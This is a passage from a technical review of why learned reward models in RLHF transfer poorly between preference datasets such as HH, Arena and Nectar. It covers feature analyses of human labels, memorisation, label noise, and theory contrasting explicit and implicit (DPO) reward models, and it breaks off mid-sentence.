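Length is easy to check because researchers already suspect that labels reward it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding features that nobody has thought of in advance, and applies it to seven datasets, including HH and Arena.

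The method first converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's content, and subtracts one from the other:

$$e_\Delta = e_A - e_B.$$

This difference contains information about how the two responses differ, but not in a form people can read. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, re-expresses it using 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. The network is trained to rebuild the original difference from the few active features, so each feature tends to capture one contrast that recurs in the dataset. A positive value means response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means response B does. Each dataset has its own autoencoder.

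The researchers next use GPT-5 to interpret each feature. It reads five pairs with extreme values of the feature and describes the contrast in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.

The labels enter only in the last step. For each feature $j$, a logistic regression predicts which response won:

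$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta),$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's value and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. Including the word count means that an effect of bullet points, for example, is not just an effect of longer answers.

Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate. This is the predicted chance that response A wins when it has more of the feature than response B, minus the chance that A wins when B has more, with the difference in length held fixed. An effect of +20 points means that when two responses are equally long, the one with more of the feature wins about 60% of the time.

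These effects are correlations, and they apply to subjective prompts, because the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code. The descriptions are also approximate. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reports difficulty reproducing the features on two other datasets, with many near-duplicates. The paper's experiments used a different embedding model and did not include HH or Arena, so they are a reason for caution about individual features rather than a failed replication of the results below.

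### Refusals, formatting and jokes

These are some of the largest effects that Movva and colleagues found in the two datasets. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the feature is active.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
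| Arena | Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | No sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH | No actionable harmful or unethical advice | +14 | 9% |
| HH | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 | 11% |
| HH | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |

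Evasive answers lose in both datasets. A model trained on either one can learn to prefer direct answers, which should help its accuracy on the other.

Arena and HH labels differ on refusals. Arena's voters penalise refusals more than any other feature the method found. The researchers read the pairs with the strongest values and found that most of the refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests. HH's crowdworkers, on balance, preferred responses that did not go along with violent or illegal requests. The analysis doesn't separate HH's helpfulness and harmlessness halves, and the helpfulness half alone may well show the opposite preference.

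Formatting has the largest positive effect in Arena and is active in nearly half the pairs, but none of the 24 features found in HH concerns formatting. HH's short conversational replies apparently don't vary enough in layout for the labels to show a preference. Training on HH therefore gives a reward model almost no evidence about headings and lists, and a preference for them learned from Arena is of little use on HH.

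Each autoencoder has its own features, so the table can't show whether the same feature changes sign between datasets. To test that, Movva and colleagues wrote a dozen general descriptions and had GPT-5-mini apply them to 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes and an informal tone both make a response more likely to win in Arena and less likely to win in HH. The sizes of these effects appear only in a chart.

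"Arena" refers to several collections here. Movva and colleagues used two later releases, of about 100,000 and 140,000 conversations, whereas Lin and colleagues used the 2023 release of 33,000. Chatbots may well have used more Markdown by the time of the later releases, so the formatting effect could be weaker in the 2023 data. In the Arena results, a feature described as producing explicit content instead of refusing has an effect of only +1 point, which is hard to reconcile with the −31 points for refusals unless one of the descriptions is imprecise.

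### How much a reversed preference can cost

The effect sizes allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy a reversed preference can cost. Suppose a feature is active in a share $q$ of the target's pairs and has a win-rate effect of size $\Delta$. For responses of equal length, a model that ranks those pairs by the feature alone is right on $50\% + \Delta/2$ of them if it has learned the target's preference, and on $50\% - \Delta/2$ if it has learned the opposite. Over the whole test set, the reversal costs

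$$\text{accuracy lost} = q\,\Delta.$$

A model that favours refusals would be right on only 34.5% of the Arena pairs where refusal is at issue, compared with 65.5% for one that penalises them. This would lower its accuracy over all Arena pairs by 5.0 points. On HH, a model that favours going along with violent or illegal requests would be right on 43% of the relevant pairs instead of 57%, which would lower its overall accuracy by only 1.3 points.

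Reversed preferences can therefore push accuracy below 50% on some kinds of pair with little effect on overall accuracy. If an Arena-trained model had the wrong preference on three HH features from the table (violent requests, harmful advice and neutral tone), it would lose about 4 points, even if no pair had more than one of these features. But the explicit Gemma-2B model trained on Arena falls 16 points short on HH. If Lin and colleagues used only the helpfulness half of HH, harmful requests should also be rarer in their test than in this analysis, so these reversals would lower accuracy even less.

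A missing preference lowers accuracy half as much as a reversed one. A model with no preference about Markdown would score about 4.3 points lower on Arena than one with the correct preference. That is a large part of the explicit HH-trained Gemma-2B's 6.8-point shortfall there, but the comparison assumes that formatting mattered as much in 2023.

An experiment on safety gives the best evidence that a reversed preference can ruin transfer. Movva and colleagues trained an explicit reward model on Arena, starting from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2. It scored 8.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. They then reversed the labels of the 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while accuracy on the rest of the benchmark stayed within the margin of error. Because only those labels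 had changed, the experiment shows that votes against refusals caused much of the failure, which the regressions could not show. The same votes probably explain why Lin and colleagues' Arena-trained models also scored far below 50% on the original RewardBench's safety pairs.

### What simple features leave out

If reversals account for only a few points, something else must make HH so hard for models trained on other data. One clue is how well the features predict the labels, which Movva and colleagues measure by AUC. This is the probability that a predictor rates a response that won as more likely to win than one that lost, and guessing gives 0.5.

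| Predictor | Arena | HH |
|---|---|---|
| The autoencoder's features | 0.700 | 0.587 |
| Full embeddings of the responses | 0.712 | 0.647 |
| Explicit reward model trained on the dataset | 0.716 | 0.789 |

On Arena, a short list of features recovers 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH, the features recover only 30%, and even the full embeddings recover only about half. The reward model predicts HH's labels better than Arena's, but most of the information it uses on HH is not in the list of features.

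If scores are roughly normally distributed, an AUC of 0.587 corresponds to an accuracy of about 56%. The explicit Gemma-2B models trained on Arena and UltraFeedback score 54% and 58% on HH, so they may predict HH labels about as well as simple, general features do. This is an inference from similar numbers in two different studies, and neither study tested it.

The low figure has at least two possible explanations. HH's crowdworkers may have judged on fine details that only a trained network can detect. Or the features may predict poorly because the analysis combines HH's helpfulness and harmlessness halves. If refusals are usually rejected in one half and preferred in the other, a regression that gives refusal a single weight will find a weak effect, whereas a reward model can use the prompt to predict which response is preferred. Running the method on the helpfulness half alone would distinguish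 between these explanations.

### What reward models pick up

Labels may favour a feature that a reward model doesn't learn, so what the trained models rely on also matters. Verhoeven and colleagues studied this in explicit reward models with 1 billion parameters, using two datasets of human choices, PRISM and Community Alignment, rather than HH or Arena. PRISM has 57,900 pairs, with responses from 21 language models. Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs, with every response from the same Llama model.

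Their measure is counterfactual. It compares how reward models treat a pair when they have trained on it with how they treat it when they haven't. The researchers drew 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset and trained a reward model on each one, arranging the subsets so that every pair was in 20 of them and absent from the other 5. For each pair,

$$\text{memorisation} = \underbrace{\bar{p}_{\text{in}}}_{\text{mean over 20 models}} - \underbrace{\bar{p}_{\text{out}}}_{\text{mean over 5 models}},$$

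where $p$ is the probability a model gives to the preferred response winning. If the two means are 0.90 and 0.85, the models could mostly work out the answer from other pairs. If they are 0.90 and 0.30, a general rule pointed the wrong way and the models had to memorise the exception. All of a user's pairs stayed together, so the models could not learn a user's tastes from one pair and apply them to another that was supposed to be new.

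Verhoeven and colleagues then trained another small network to predict these quantities from 84 features of the responses and information about the users and conversations. On unseen PRISM pairs, which language model wrote each response mattered most, with an average contribution of 0.44 on the study's scale. Length and complexity came next at 0.36, followed by a group of behaviours that includes complying and refusing, at 0.25. The reward models' input did not include the language models' names, so their scores must have depended on differences in style.

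On new pairs, the reward models tended to give higher scores to long, compliant answers in the style of generally popular language models. When a user had chosen a short answer, a refusal or a less popular model's response, the reward models often got the pair right only after training on it. On Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the responses, they instead memorised the choices of less educated users, nearly all of whom came from a later recruitment wave.

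Memorisation is probably higher here than in ordinary use, because Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three passes over the data even though accuracy peaked after one. On PRISM, accuracy fell from 65% after the first pass to 63% at the end. The factors ranked in much the same order in a smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model. Verhoeven and colleagues expect these shortcuts to reduce accuracy on other datasets, but they did not test their models on any.

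If the same thing happens with the datasets in Lin and colleagues' tests, it would explain part of the pattern in their results. Arena, Nectar and UltraFeedback all compare responses from different chat models, so a reward model can learn which models' styles usually win. That knowledge is almost useless on HH, because nearly all of its responses come from one family of Anthropic models. Reward models trained on Arena or UltraFeedback would then do well on each other's kind of data and badly on HH, as the Gemma-2B models do. However, this shortcut doesn't explain why the explicit HH-trained model, which had little chance to learn it, is about as accurate on Nectar as the models trained on Arena and UltraFeedback.

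### Dataset size, noise and similar responses

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a 55,000-conversation release of Arena, using explicit reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Its results help address the fifteenfold difference in size among Lin and colleagues' training sets.

Adding more data from the same source often helped little. On HH, models needed only 10% to 25% of the pairs, depending on the model, to reach 95% of their final accuracy. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores. UltraFeedback gave the best results on RewardBench's chat section at every training size, which suggests that its 340,000 pairs don't fully explain its success as a source in Lin and colleagues' tests. This evidence is indirect because Shen and colleagues did not train models on one of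 the four datasets and test them on another.

To study noise, they reversed 30% of the training labels at random and measured how much of the original accuracy remained:

| Starting model | HH | Arena | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 88.6% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| TinyLlama-1B | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 78.9% | 94.6% | 93.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 92.7% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

HH is less robust to noise than Shen and colleagues suggest when they call all of their datasets extremely robust. Their figures are the share of total accuracy a model keeps, and guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model starts at 70% accuracy and falls to guessing, it still keeps 71% of its accuracy. With the same starting point, Llama-2-7B's 78.9% on HH would mean an accuracy of about 55%, so it would have lost most of what it had learned. On Arena, the same calculation gives 66%.

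HH's greater sensitivity to added label errors fits the other evidence that its labels were already noisy, since extra errors do more damage when the labels carry less signal. Llama-2-7B-chat is an exception, but its developers had already trained it on part of HH. Random noise weakens a preference without reversing it, so noisy labels could make HH a poorer training set but could not by themselves teach a model the wrong preferences.

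The two responses in a pair also tend to be much more alike in HH than in UltraFeedback, as measured by embedding similarity. This could make HH harder for reward models trained on other datasets, because broad differences in style or content would less often separate the winner from the loser. The similarity seems to matter less when HH is the training data. When Shen and colleagues trained only on pairs with dissimilar responses, the 350-million-parameter model often improved, but models with a billion or more parameters did about as well on a random selection of the same size. They had removed all examples longer than 512 tokens, so these comparisons leave out many of the long answers that make the other datasets unlike HH.

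### Does Arena resemble Nectar?

The natural explanation for good transfer from Arena to Nectar is that both contain ordinary chatbot requests answered by similar assistants. Only parts of this explanation are based on measurements.

| Possible reason | Known or measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Similar prompts | Nectar takes some prompts from lmsys-chat-1M, a set of chats collected by Arena's operator | These prompts make up enough of Nectar to affect accuracy |
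| Similar responses | Both datasets compare answers from several chat models | The same styles tend to win in both |
| Shared taste for elaborate answers | Reward models trained on either dataset favour them on RM-Bench | Arena's voters and GPT-4 favour them to a similar degree |
| Different views of refusals | Arena's voters penalise refusals heavily | GPT-4 penalises them less, which would hurt transfer |

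The change of judge is the biggest uncertainty, because we don't know how often Arena's voters and GPT-4 would agree. GPT-4 also labelled UltraFeedback, and explicit reward models trained on UltraFeedback predict Arena votes as well as models trained on Arena do, so a model can learn much of what Arena's voters like from GPT-4's labels. This is some reassurance, but the transfer is in the opposite direction and from a much larger dataset.

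GPT-4 and Arena voters are most likely to disagree about refusals. Some of Nectar's prompts come from HH and may include harmful requests. If GPT-4 ranked refusals of those requests highly, a model trained on Arena would misrank many of those pairs, and its errors on Nectar would be concentrated there. Lin and colleagues report only a single accuracy figure for Nectar, so their results can't confirm this.

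Training on Arena gives higher accuracy on Nectar than training on HH only when the reward models are implicit. This may be because the implicit HH model does badly on Nectar, perhaps because it prefers plainer answers, rather than because Arena and Nectar are especially similar.

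## Theory: when a learned reward carries over, and why implicit models lose more

A reward model can lose accuracy on a new dataset even if the new judges have exactly the same preferences as the old ones. A small mathematical model with invented numbers illustrates how this can happen. It treats a score as a weighted sum of features, which suits explicit reward models better than implicit ones.

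### Two features and an angle

Describe each response by a list of features, such as the quality of its substance and the elaborateness of its style. For a pair of responses, let $d$ be the difference between their lists. A reward model with weights $w$ prefers the first response when $w^\top d$ is positive. The target dataset's judge, with weights $v$, prefers it when $v^\top d$ is positive. Suppose the differences follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with covariance matrix $S$, which records how much each feature varies between responses and which features vary together. Then

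$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{w^\top S v}{\sqrt{w^\top S w \cdot v^\top S v}}.$$

To see why, we can plot the feature difference between the two responses in each pair as a point, and rescale the features until the cloud of points is round. One line through the centre separates the pairs where the model scores the first response higher from those where it scores the second higher. Another line separates the pairs by the judge's preference, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two lines. The model and judge rank the responses differently only for points in the two wedges of angle $\theta$ between the lines, which contain a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of the points.

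Now suppose the judge cares only about substance, so $v = (1, 0)$, but the model has learned to reward substance and elaborate style equally, so $w = (1, 1)$. Substance differences have a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the model's accuracy for three spreads of style differences, and for a judge who dislikes elaborate style.

| Standard deviation of style differences | Judge ignores style, $v = (1, 0)$ | Judge dislikes elaborate style, $v = (1, -1)$ |
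|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 70% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 30% |

In the middle column, accuracy falls from 85% to 65% because the responses differ more in style, so the model's unwanted style preference decides more of the pairs. The model and the judge stay the same. If the first row were the source dataset and the last row the target, the source drop would be 20 points, caused entirely by the changed mix of responses. Moving from the middle column to the last changes the judge's standards instead.

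We can't tell from accuracy alone which change took place. A judge with the opposite taste in style lowers accuracy only a little if the responses hardly differ in style. The model scores 70% in that case (first row), compared with 65% for a judge who ignores style when the responses vary a lot in style. For the same reason, the flipped preferences that Movva and colleagues found in Arena and HH would each lower accuracy by only a few points.

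Even an accuracy far below 50% doesn't prove that standards have changed. Suppose the better answer is also the more elaborate one in 80% of the source dataset's pairs. A model that scores only style then gets 80% of pairs right, so training does little to make it learn substance. If the more elaborate answer is better in only half of the target dataset's pairs, the model's accuracy falls to 50%, and if that share is 20%, its accuracy falls to 20%, even if the judge cares only about substance in both datasets. The RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer is more elaborate work like this, and the explicit models trained on Nectar and Arena scored far below 50% on them.

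### Why transfer can differ by direction

The covariance in the formula belongs to the target dataset, so swapping source and target can change the result. Suppose only HH's crowdworkers cared about the second feature, so that HH's judge has weights $(1, 1)$ and Arena's has $(1, 0)$, and each reward model learns its own judge's weights perfectly. If this feature varies widely in HH (standard deviation 2) but little in Arena (0.5), the Arena model reaches 65% accuracy on HH, while the HH model reaches 85% on Arena.

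The Gemma-2B results fit that direction, with a far larger loss from Arena to HH than from HH to Arena. But the formula would give the opposite result if the second feature were Markdown formatting, which presumably varies more in Arena and which Arena's voters reward but HH's labelers do not. The model explains how transfer can be asymmetric, but it can't predict the direction for real datasets without measurements of which features vary and how much weight each judge gives them.

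### One training step in each kind of model

The angle formula takes the features as given, but explicit and implicit reward models effectively use different ones. Razin and colleagues showed this by working out how a single training step changes the score of a response outside the training data.

Take one training pair, with prompt $x$, chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, and an unseen response $\bar y$ to some prompt $\bar x$. Razin and colleagues assume that training leaves the network's internal vectors unchanged and adjusts only the last layer. For an explicit model, the last layer is the weight vector $w$. The training loss pushes $w$ towards the chosen response's vector and away from the rejected one's, so the step adds $\eta g\,(h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-})$ to $w$. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the model still gives to the rejected response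 winning. The unseen response's score therefore changes by

$$\Delta r_{\text{exp}}(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta g \,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \big\rangle.$$

A response's score goes up if its internal vector is closer in direction to the chosen response's vector than to the rejected one's. The formula doesn't include the words themselves. Since language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar internal vectors, the score of a paraphrase of a good answer should rise along with the original's.

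An implicit model's score is a sum of log-probabilities, one for each token. Its last layer is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The same calculation gives, up to terms in $\eta^2$,

$$\Delta r_{\text{imp}}(\bar x, \bar y) \approx \eta g \beta^2 \left[\sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^+)\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}, h_{x,y^+_{<l}}\big\rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^-)\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}, h_{x,y^-_{<l}}\big\rangle\right].$$

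The sums compare every position $k$ in the unseen response with every position $l$ in a training response, and $h_{x,y_{<l}}$ is the internal vector just before token $l$. Each comparison has a coefficient between −2 and 2:

$$\rho_{k,l}(y) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = y_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, y_{<l}) - \pi(y_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \big\langle \pi(\cdot \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}),\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<l})\big\rangle.$$

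The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. When they are identical, the coefficient is always positive, and similar contexts help the unseen response just as they do in an explicit model. When the tokens differ, the coefficient can be negative, and is likely to be if each token could plausibly replace the other, as synonyms typically can. So training an implicit model to raise the score of one good answer can lower the score of another that makes the same point in different words.

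An invented example with one-word answers shows the difference. Before training, the model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.3 each, and "certainly" and "nope" 0.2 each. The training pair prefers "yes" to "no". The scale factor common to both formulas can be left out.

| Answer | Change in implicit score | Internal vector | Change in explicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | +1 | (1, 0) | +2 |
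| no | −1 | (−1, 0) | −2 |
| certainly | 0 | (0.9, 0.4) | +1.8 |
| nope | 0 | (−0.9, 0.4) | −1.8 |

For "certainly", the coefficient for "yes" is $-0.2 - 0.3 + 0.26 = -0.24$, where 0.26 is the sum of the four squared probabilities. The coefficient for "no" is the same, so the two cancel. The implicit model has learned to separate only the two training words, while the explicit model has learned a direction that also separates the two words absent from training.

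### A case where implicit models cannot generalise

Razin and colleagues turned this into a theorem. It assumes that the internal vectors stay fixed, that every training response is a single token, and that both kinds of model are able to rank all the training pairs correctly. Training uses gradient descent with a sufficiently small learning rate. The test pairs also consist of single tokens, none of which appear as responses in training. Then:

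- Both models fit the training data perfectly in the end.
- The implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% at every stage of training, because its two scores always tie and a tie counts as half.
- After enough training, the explicit model gets right at least every test pair that $u^*$ gets right, where $u^*$ is the shortest weight vector that separates every training pair by a margin of at least 1.

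In the implicit half of the proof, training never updates the last-layer row of a token that never appears as a training response, so the difference between two such tokens' rows stays at its initial value, and better internal vectors cannot help. The explicit half relies on a known result that gradient descent makes the weights of a classifier like this converge in direction to $u^*$.

The guarantee for explicit models depends on the internal vectors. If these don't place "certainly" near "yes", $u^*$ may rank the unseen words badly, and an explicit model will too. The theorem's setting is also very different from chat. In real responses, almost every common token appears in training, and the contexts of two responses diverge after the first word, so the cancellation no longer holds. The one-step formula is more useful for real datasets because it allows responses of any length, but it still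 treats the internal vectors as fixed. Full training adds terms that depend on the network's architecture.

### Paraphrases of "yes" and "no"

The first experiment used a setting close to the theorem's but trained all the models' parameters. Razin and colleagues took statements from the Persona dataset, in which models are asked whether they agree with each one, and wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree. Starting from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, they trained explicit and implicit reward models on 80 prompts to prefer agreement. They then replaced the responses with paraphrases.

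Both kinds of model ranked all the original responses correctly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit models fell to about 2%. Changing the learning rate and $\beta$ made no real difference. $u^*$, calculated from the internal vectors before training, already ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the others, as the theorem suggests.

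An accuracy of 2% is far below the theorem's 50%, and the wording of the responses may be partly responsible. Both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My response would be". Two of the four original disagreeing responses begin with "My judgement", and none of the agreeing ones begin with "My". An implicit model trained to lower the probability of "My" at the start of a response would give every agreeing paraphrase a lower score. This is still the kind of failure the formula describes, because the score depends on a shared word instead of the meaning. With only two paraphrases on each side, the experiment shows that implicit models can rank paraphrases backwards, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

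### Rewording, translation and new subjects

In the larger experiment, Razin and colleagues trained each of six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They trained each one as an explicit and as an implicit model, with three random seeds. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. To test a change of subject, the researchers used mathematics and code pairs from RewardBench and mathematics pairs from RewardMATH. Each test had 200 pairs. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

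| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit models score higher than the implicit models on all the reworded tests, and on paraphrases they won all 18 comparisons between models with the same starting point and seed. However, their source drop is about the same on paraphrases (6.5 points, against 6.7 for implicit models) and larger in French (10.7 against 3.0) and Spanish (9.0 against 3.4). The implicit models do worse on reworded responses mainly because they were already 10.6 points behind on the original ones.

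Razin and colleagues explain this early gap with the same theory. New UltraFeedback pairs say similar things to the training pairs in different words, so even the ordinary test set involves a change of wording. If so, more training data should help implicit models catch up by showing them more wordings. This fits the results of Lin and colleagues, who used much larger training sets and found that the two kinds of model did about equally well on their own test sets. But the studies differ in too many other ways for this to count as a test of the explanation.

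A second set of models, trained on 1,000 RewardMATH pairs, gives a cleaner comparison because the explicit and implicit models have nearly the same accuracy before the data shifts (97.1% and 97.2%). On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit models score 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. Razin and colleagues count this shift as a change of wording because the subject is still mathematics.

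On these pairs, however, a model can score very high or very low just by favouring one answer format, the flaw that Wu and colleagues exposed. This may have inflated both the explicit models' 47-point lead here and the implicit models' 22-point lead after training on UltraFeedback. On RewardMATH, the two kinds of model tie after training on UltraFeedback. The best evidence that implicit models can do better on a new subject therefore comes from code, where they lead by 7.6 points after training on UltraFeedback and by 13.6 after training on mathematics.

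The paraphrases seem good. Razin and colleagues found one bad paraphrase among the 40 they checked by hand, and GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of the full 400. These checks covered the meaning of each response, but not whether people would still prefer the same one.

### Explanations that did not hold up

Before this work, the usual explanation was that implicit models have a harder task. Raising a response's implicit score means raising its probability relative to the reference model, so an implicit model seems to need to learn to write good answers, whereas an explicit model only has to recognise them. Writing a correct proof, for example, is harder than checking one, so the implicit model should be less accurate.

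Razin and colleagues proved that this reasoning is wrong, at least for tasks with correct and incorrect answers. If we multiply the reference model's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one, every correct answer gets an implicit score exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. The new model therefore ranks all such pairs perfectly, but its total probability of writing a correct answer is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, that factor is about 22,000, so if the reference model had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer, the new model's chance is at most about 1 in 45,000.

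The researchers tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but computer scientists believe finding one is hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid route and one invalid one. On 200 new networks, the implicit models ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit models 98.0%. When they sampled one route per network from the implicit models, none of the routes were valid, even for the training networks.

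So a model can give good answers higher implicit scores without being able to write them. The result doesn't rule out that the pressure to write well interferes with ranking in open-ended chat, where answers aren't clearly correct or incorrect.

Two other differences also did not explain the gap. An implicit score draws on the internal vectors at every position in a response, while an explicit score normally uses only the last one. The pattern stayed the same when Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on the average of these vectors, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit score. They ran both checks only with Llama-3.1-8B.

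A third kind of reward model also gives some support to their account. Its score is the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether a response to a prompt is correct. This score comes from the same last layer as an implicit model's score, but it is based on one fixed word instead of the words of the response. Trained on UltraFeedback, these models averaged 66.6% on the three reworded tests, almost the same as explicit models (66.5%) and well above implicit ones (60.2%).

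### The mix of pairs in training

In the two-feature model, a different mix of responses changes only the accuracy of a fixed reward model. A different mix in the training data can also change what a reward model learns, even if every judge keeps the same preferences.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, $t$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{t}$, $e^{-t}$ and 1. When the training data contain ten comparisons of each pair, DPO correctly ranks the second response first. When they contain 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and only five of each other pair, DPO ranks the second response last. With a uniform reference model, the implicit scores order two of the three pairs correctly in the first case and one in the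 second. No value of $t$ orders all three correctly, so which pairs the model gets wrong depends on how often each pair appears in the training data, and the plentiful comparisons have the most influence.

An explicit model limited to the same three scores would have the same problem, and a real language model has billions of parameters instead of one. The example shows that the problem can occur, but not that it explains any of the gap in real tests.

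*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows a related problem when users want different things. DPO's ranking then depends on the mix of responses in the dataset, even with unlimited data. In one example with two equally common responses, raising a third response's share from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's preference between the first two.

Training on pooled votes ranks a response by its average success against the responses it is compared with. Suppose A narrowly beats B, but B beats C far more often than A does. Adding comparisons with C then raises B's average above A's. Explicit reward models are trained with the same loss as implicit ones, so this should affect both. HH and Arena both pool the choices of many people, and their responses come from different language models, so some of the apparent difference in taste between the two datasets could come from which responses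 were compared.

### How well the theory fits HH, Nectar and Arena

The theory applies naturally to the shift from HH to Nectar and Arena, where Lin and colleagues' implicit Gemma-2B model scored almost five points below the explicit one. HH's short conversational replies share few set phrases with the long, structured answers of later chatbots, so if implicit models depend more on particular words than explicit models do, they should lose more accuracy.

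But the subject matter changes along with the wording, and Razin and colleagues found that implicit models do as well as explicit ones or better when the subject changes. Their theory doesn't predict which effect is larger when both changes happen at once, so it is consistent with an implicit model losing more, the same, or less accuracy than an explicit one from HH to Nectar.

The other dataset shifts give the theory mixed support. It can explain why the implicit Gemma-2B is slightly ahead when the data shifts from HH to Reddit summaries (a large change of subject) and from Arena to Nectar (if different chatbots share a lot of vocabulary). It can't easily explain why the same model is far behind when the data shifts from UltraFeedback to WebGPT, where the task also changes. Nobody has measured how much the wording of these datasets overlaps, so it is easy to fit the explanation to each result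 afterwards.

Length is another possible cause, which Razin and colleagues did not test. An implicit score, unlike an explicit one, adds up a change in log-probability for every token, so small changes accumulate over a long response. Earlier work by Razin and other colleagues showed that DPO can lower the probability even of chosen responses. Suppose that a DPO model trained on short replies lowers the log-probability of unfamiliar text by an average of 0.05 per token. A 40-token answer then loses $2\beta$ and a 400-token answer loses $20\beta$, which gives the shorter answer an advantage of $18\beta$ that is unrelated to quality.

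This would help explain why the implicit HH model scores plainer answers higher on RM-Bench, and perhaps why it loses so much accuracy on Nectar and Arena. A simple test is to divide each implicit score by the length of the response and measure accuracy again. If the gap between the two kinds of model closed, length would be a better explanation than vocabulary.

### What the 2026 bounds cover

Several theoretical papers from 2026 put limits on how badly a reward model or a trained policy can do on new data. The one that deals most directly with shift is by Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They consider a reward model trained on one distribution of prompts and responses, $D_{\text{train}}$, and used on another, $D_\theta$, which the current policy produces. The resulting error in the policy's expected reward satisfies

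$$\text{error} \;\le\; \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_\theta \,\|\, D_{\text{train}})} \;\times\; \sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}.$$

$L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error against the true reward on the training distribution. The first factor, the coverage coefficient, is 1 when the training and new distributions are identical and grows as the new one puts more weight on text that was rare in training. Tang and colleagues also show that this coefficient is at most the product of one coefficient for prompt shift and another for response shift.

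The coefficient depends on the direction of the shift. If style follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 2 in training and 0.5 in use, the coefficient is about 1.7. In the opposite direction it is infinite, because the training data contain too few of the extreme styles that are common in use. This fits the intuition that a varied dataset is better to train on than a narrow one.

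For language models, the coefficient tends to be very large. If the reward model's training data came from the starting model, the square of the coefficient equals the average probability ratio that exceeded $e^{25}$ in Anthropic's runs, so the coefficient would be at least $e^{12.5}$, or about 270,000. Rewards in this theory lie between 0 and 1, so the bound would be useful only if the reward model's typical training error were below about 0.000004.

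The bound also applies to expected reward rather than pairwise accuracy. Adding 0.2 to every response's score creates an error of 0.2 in expected reward without changing any rankings. An error of 0.01 hardly affects expected reward but can reverse the ranking of two responses whose true scores are 0.005 apart. The theory also uses the same true reward for both distributions, so it covers changes in prompts and responses but not a change of judge.

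Two other bounds are less relevant to transfer. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) study how well a policy trained on a limited set of prompts performs on new ones. They assume access to the true rewards, so their analysis involves no learned reward model. *VRM* (2026) bounds the share of pairs that a reward model ranks wrongly, but only when the training and test pairs come from the same distribution.

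The bound closest to a cross-dataset test is in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* It starts from the fact that a model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the gap between two scores is smaller than the true gap. In simplified form, for any threshold $k$,

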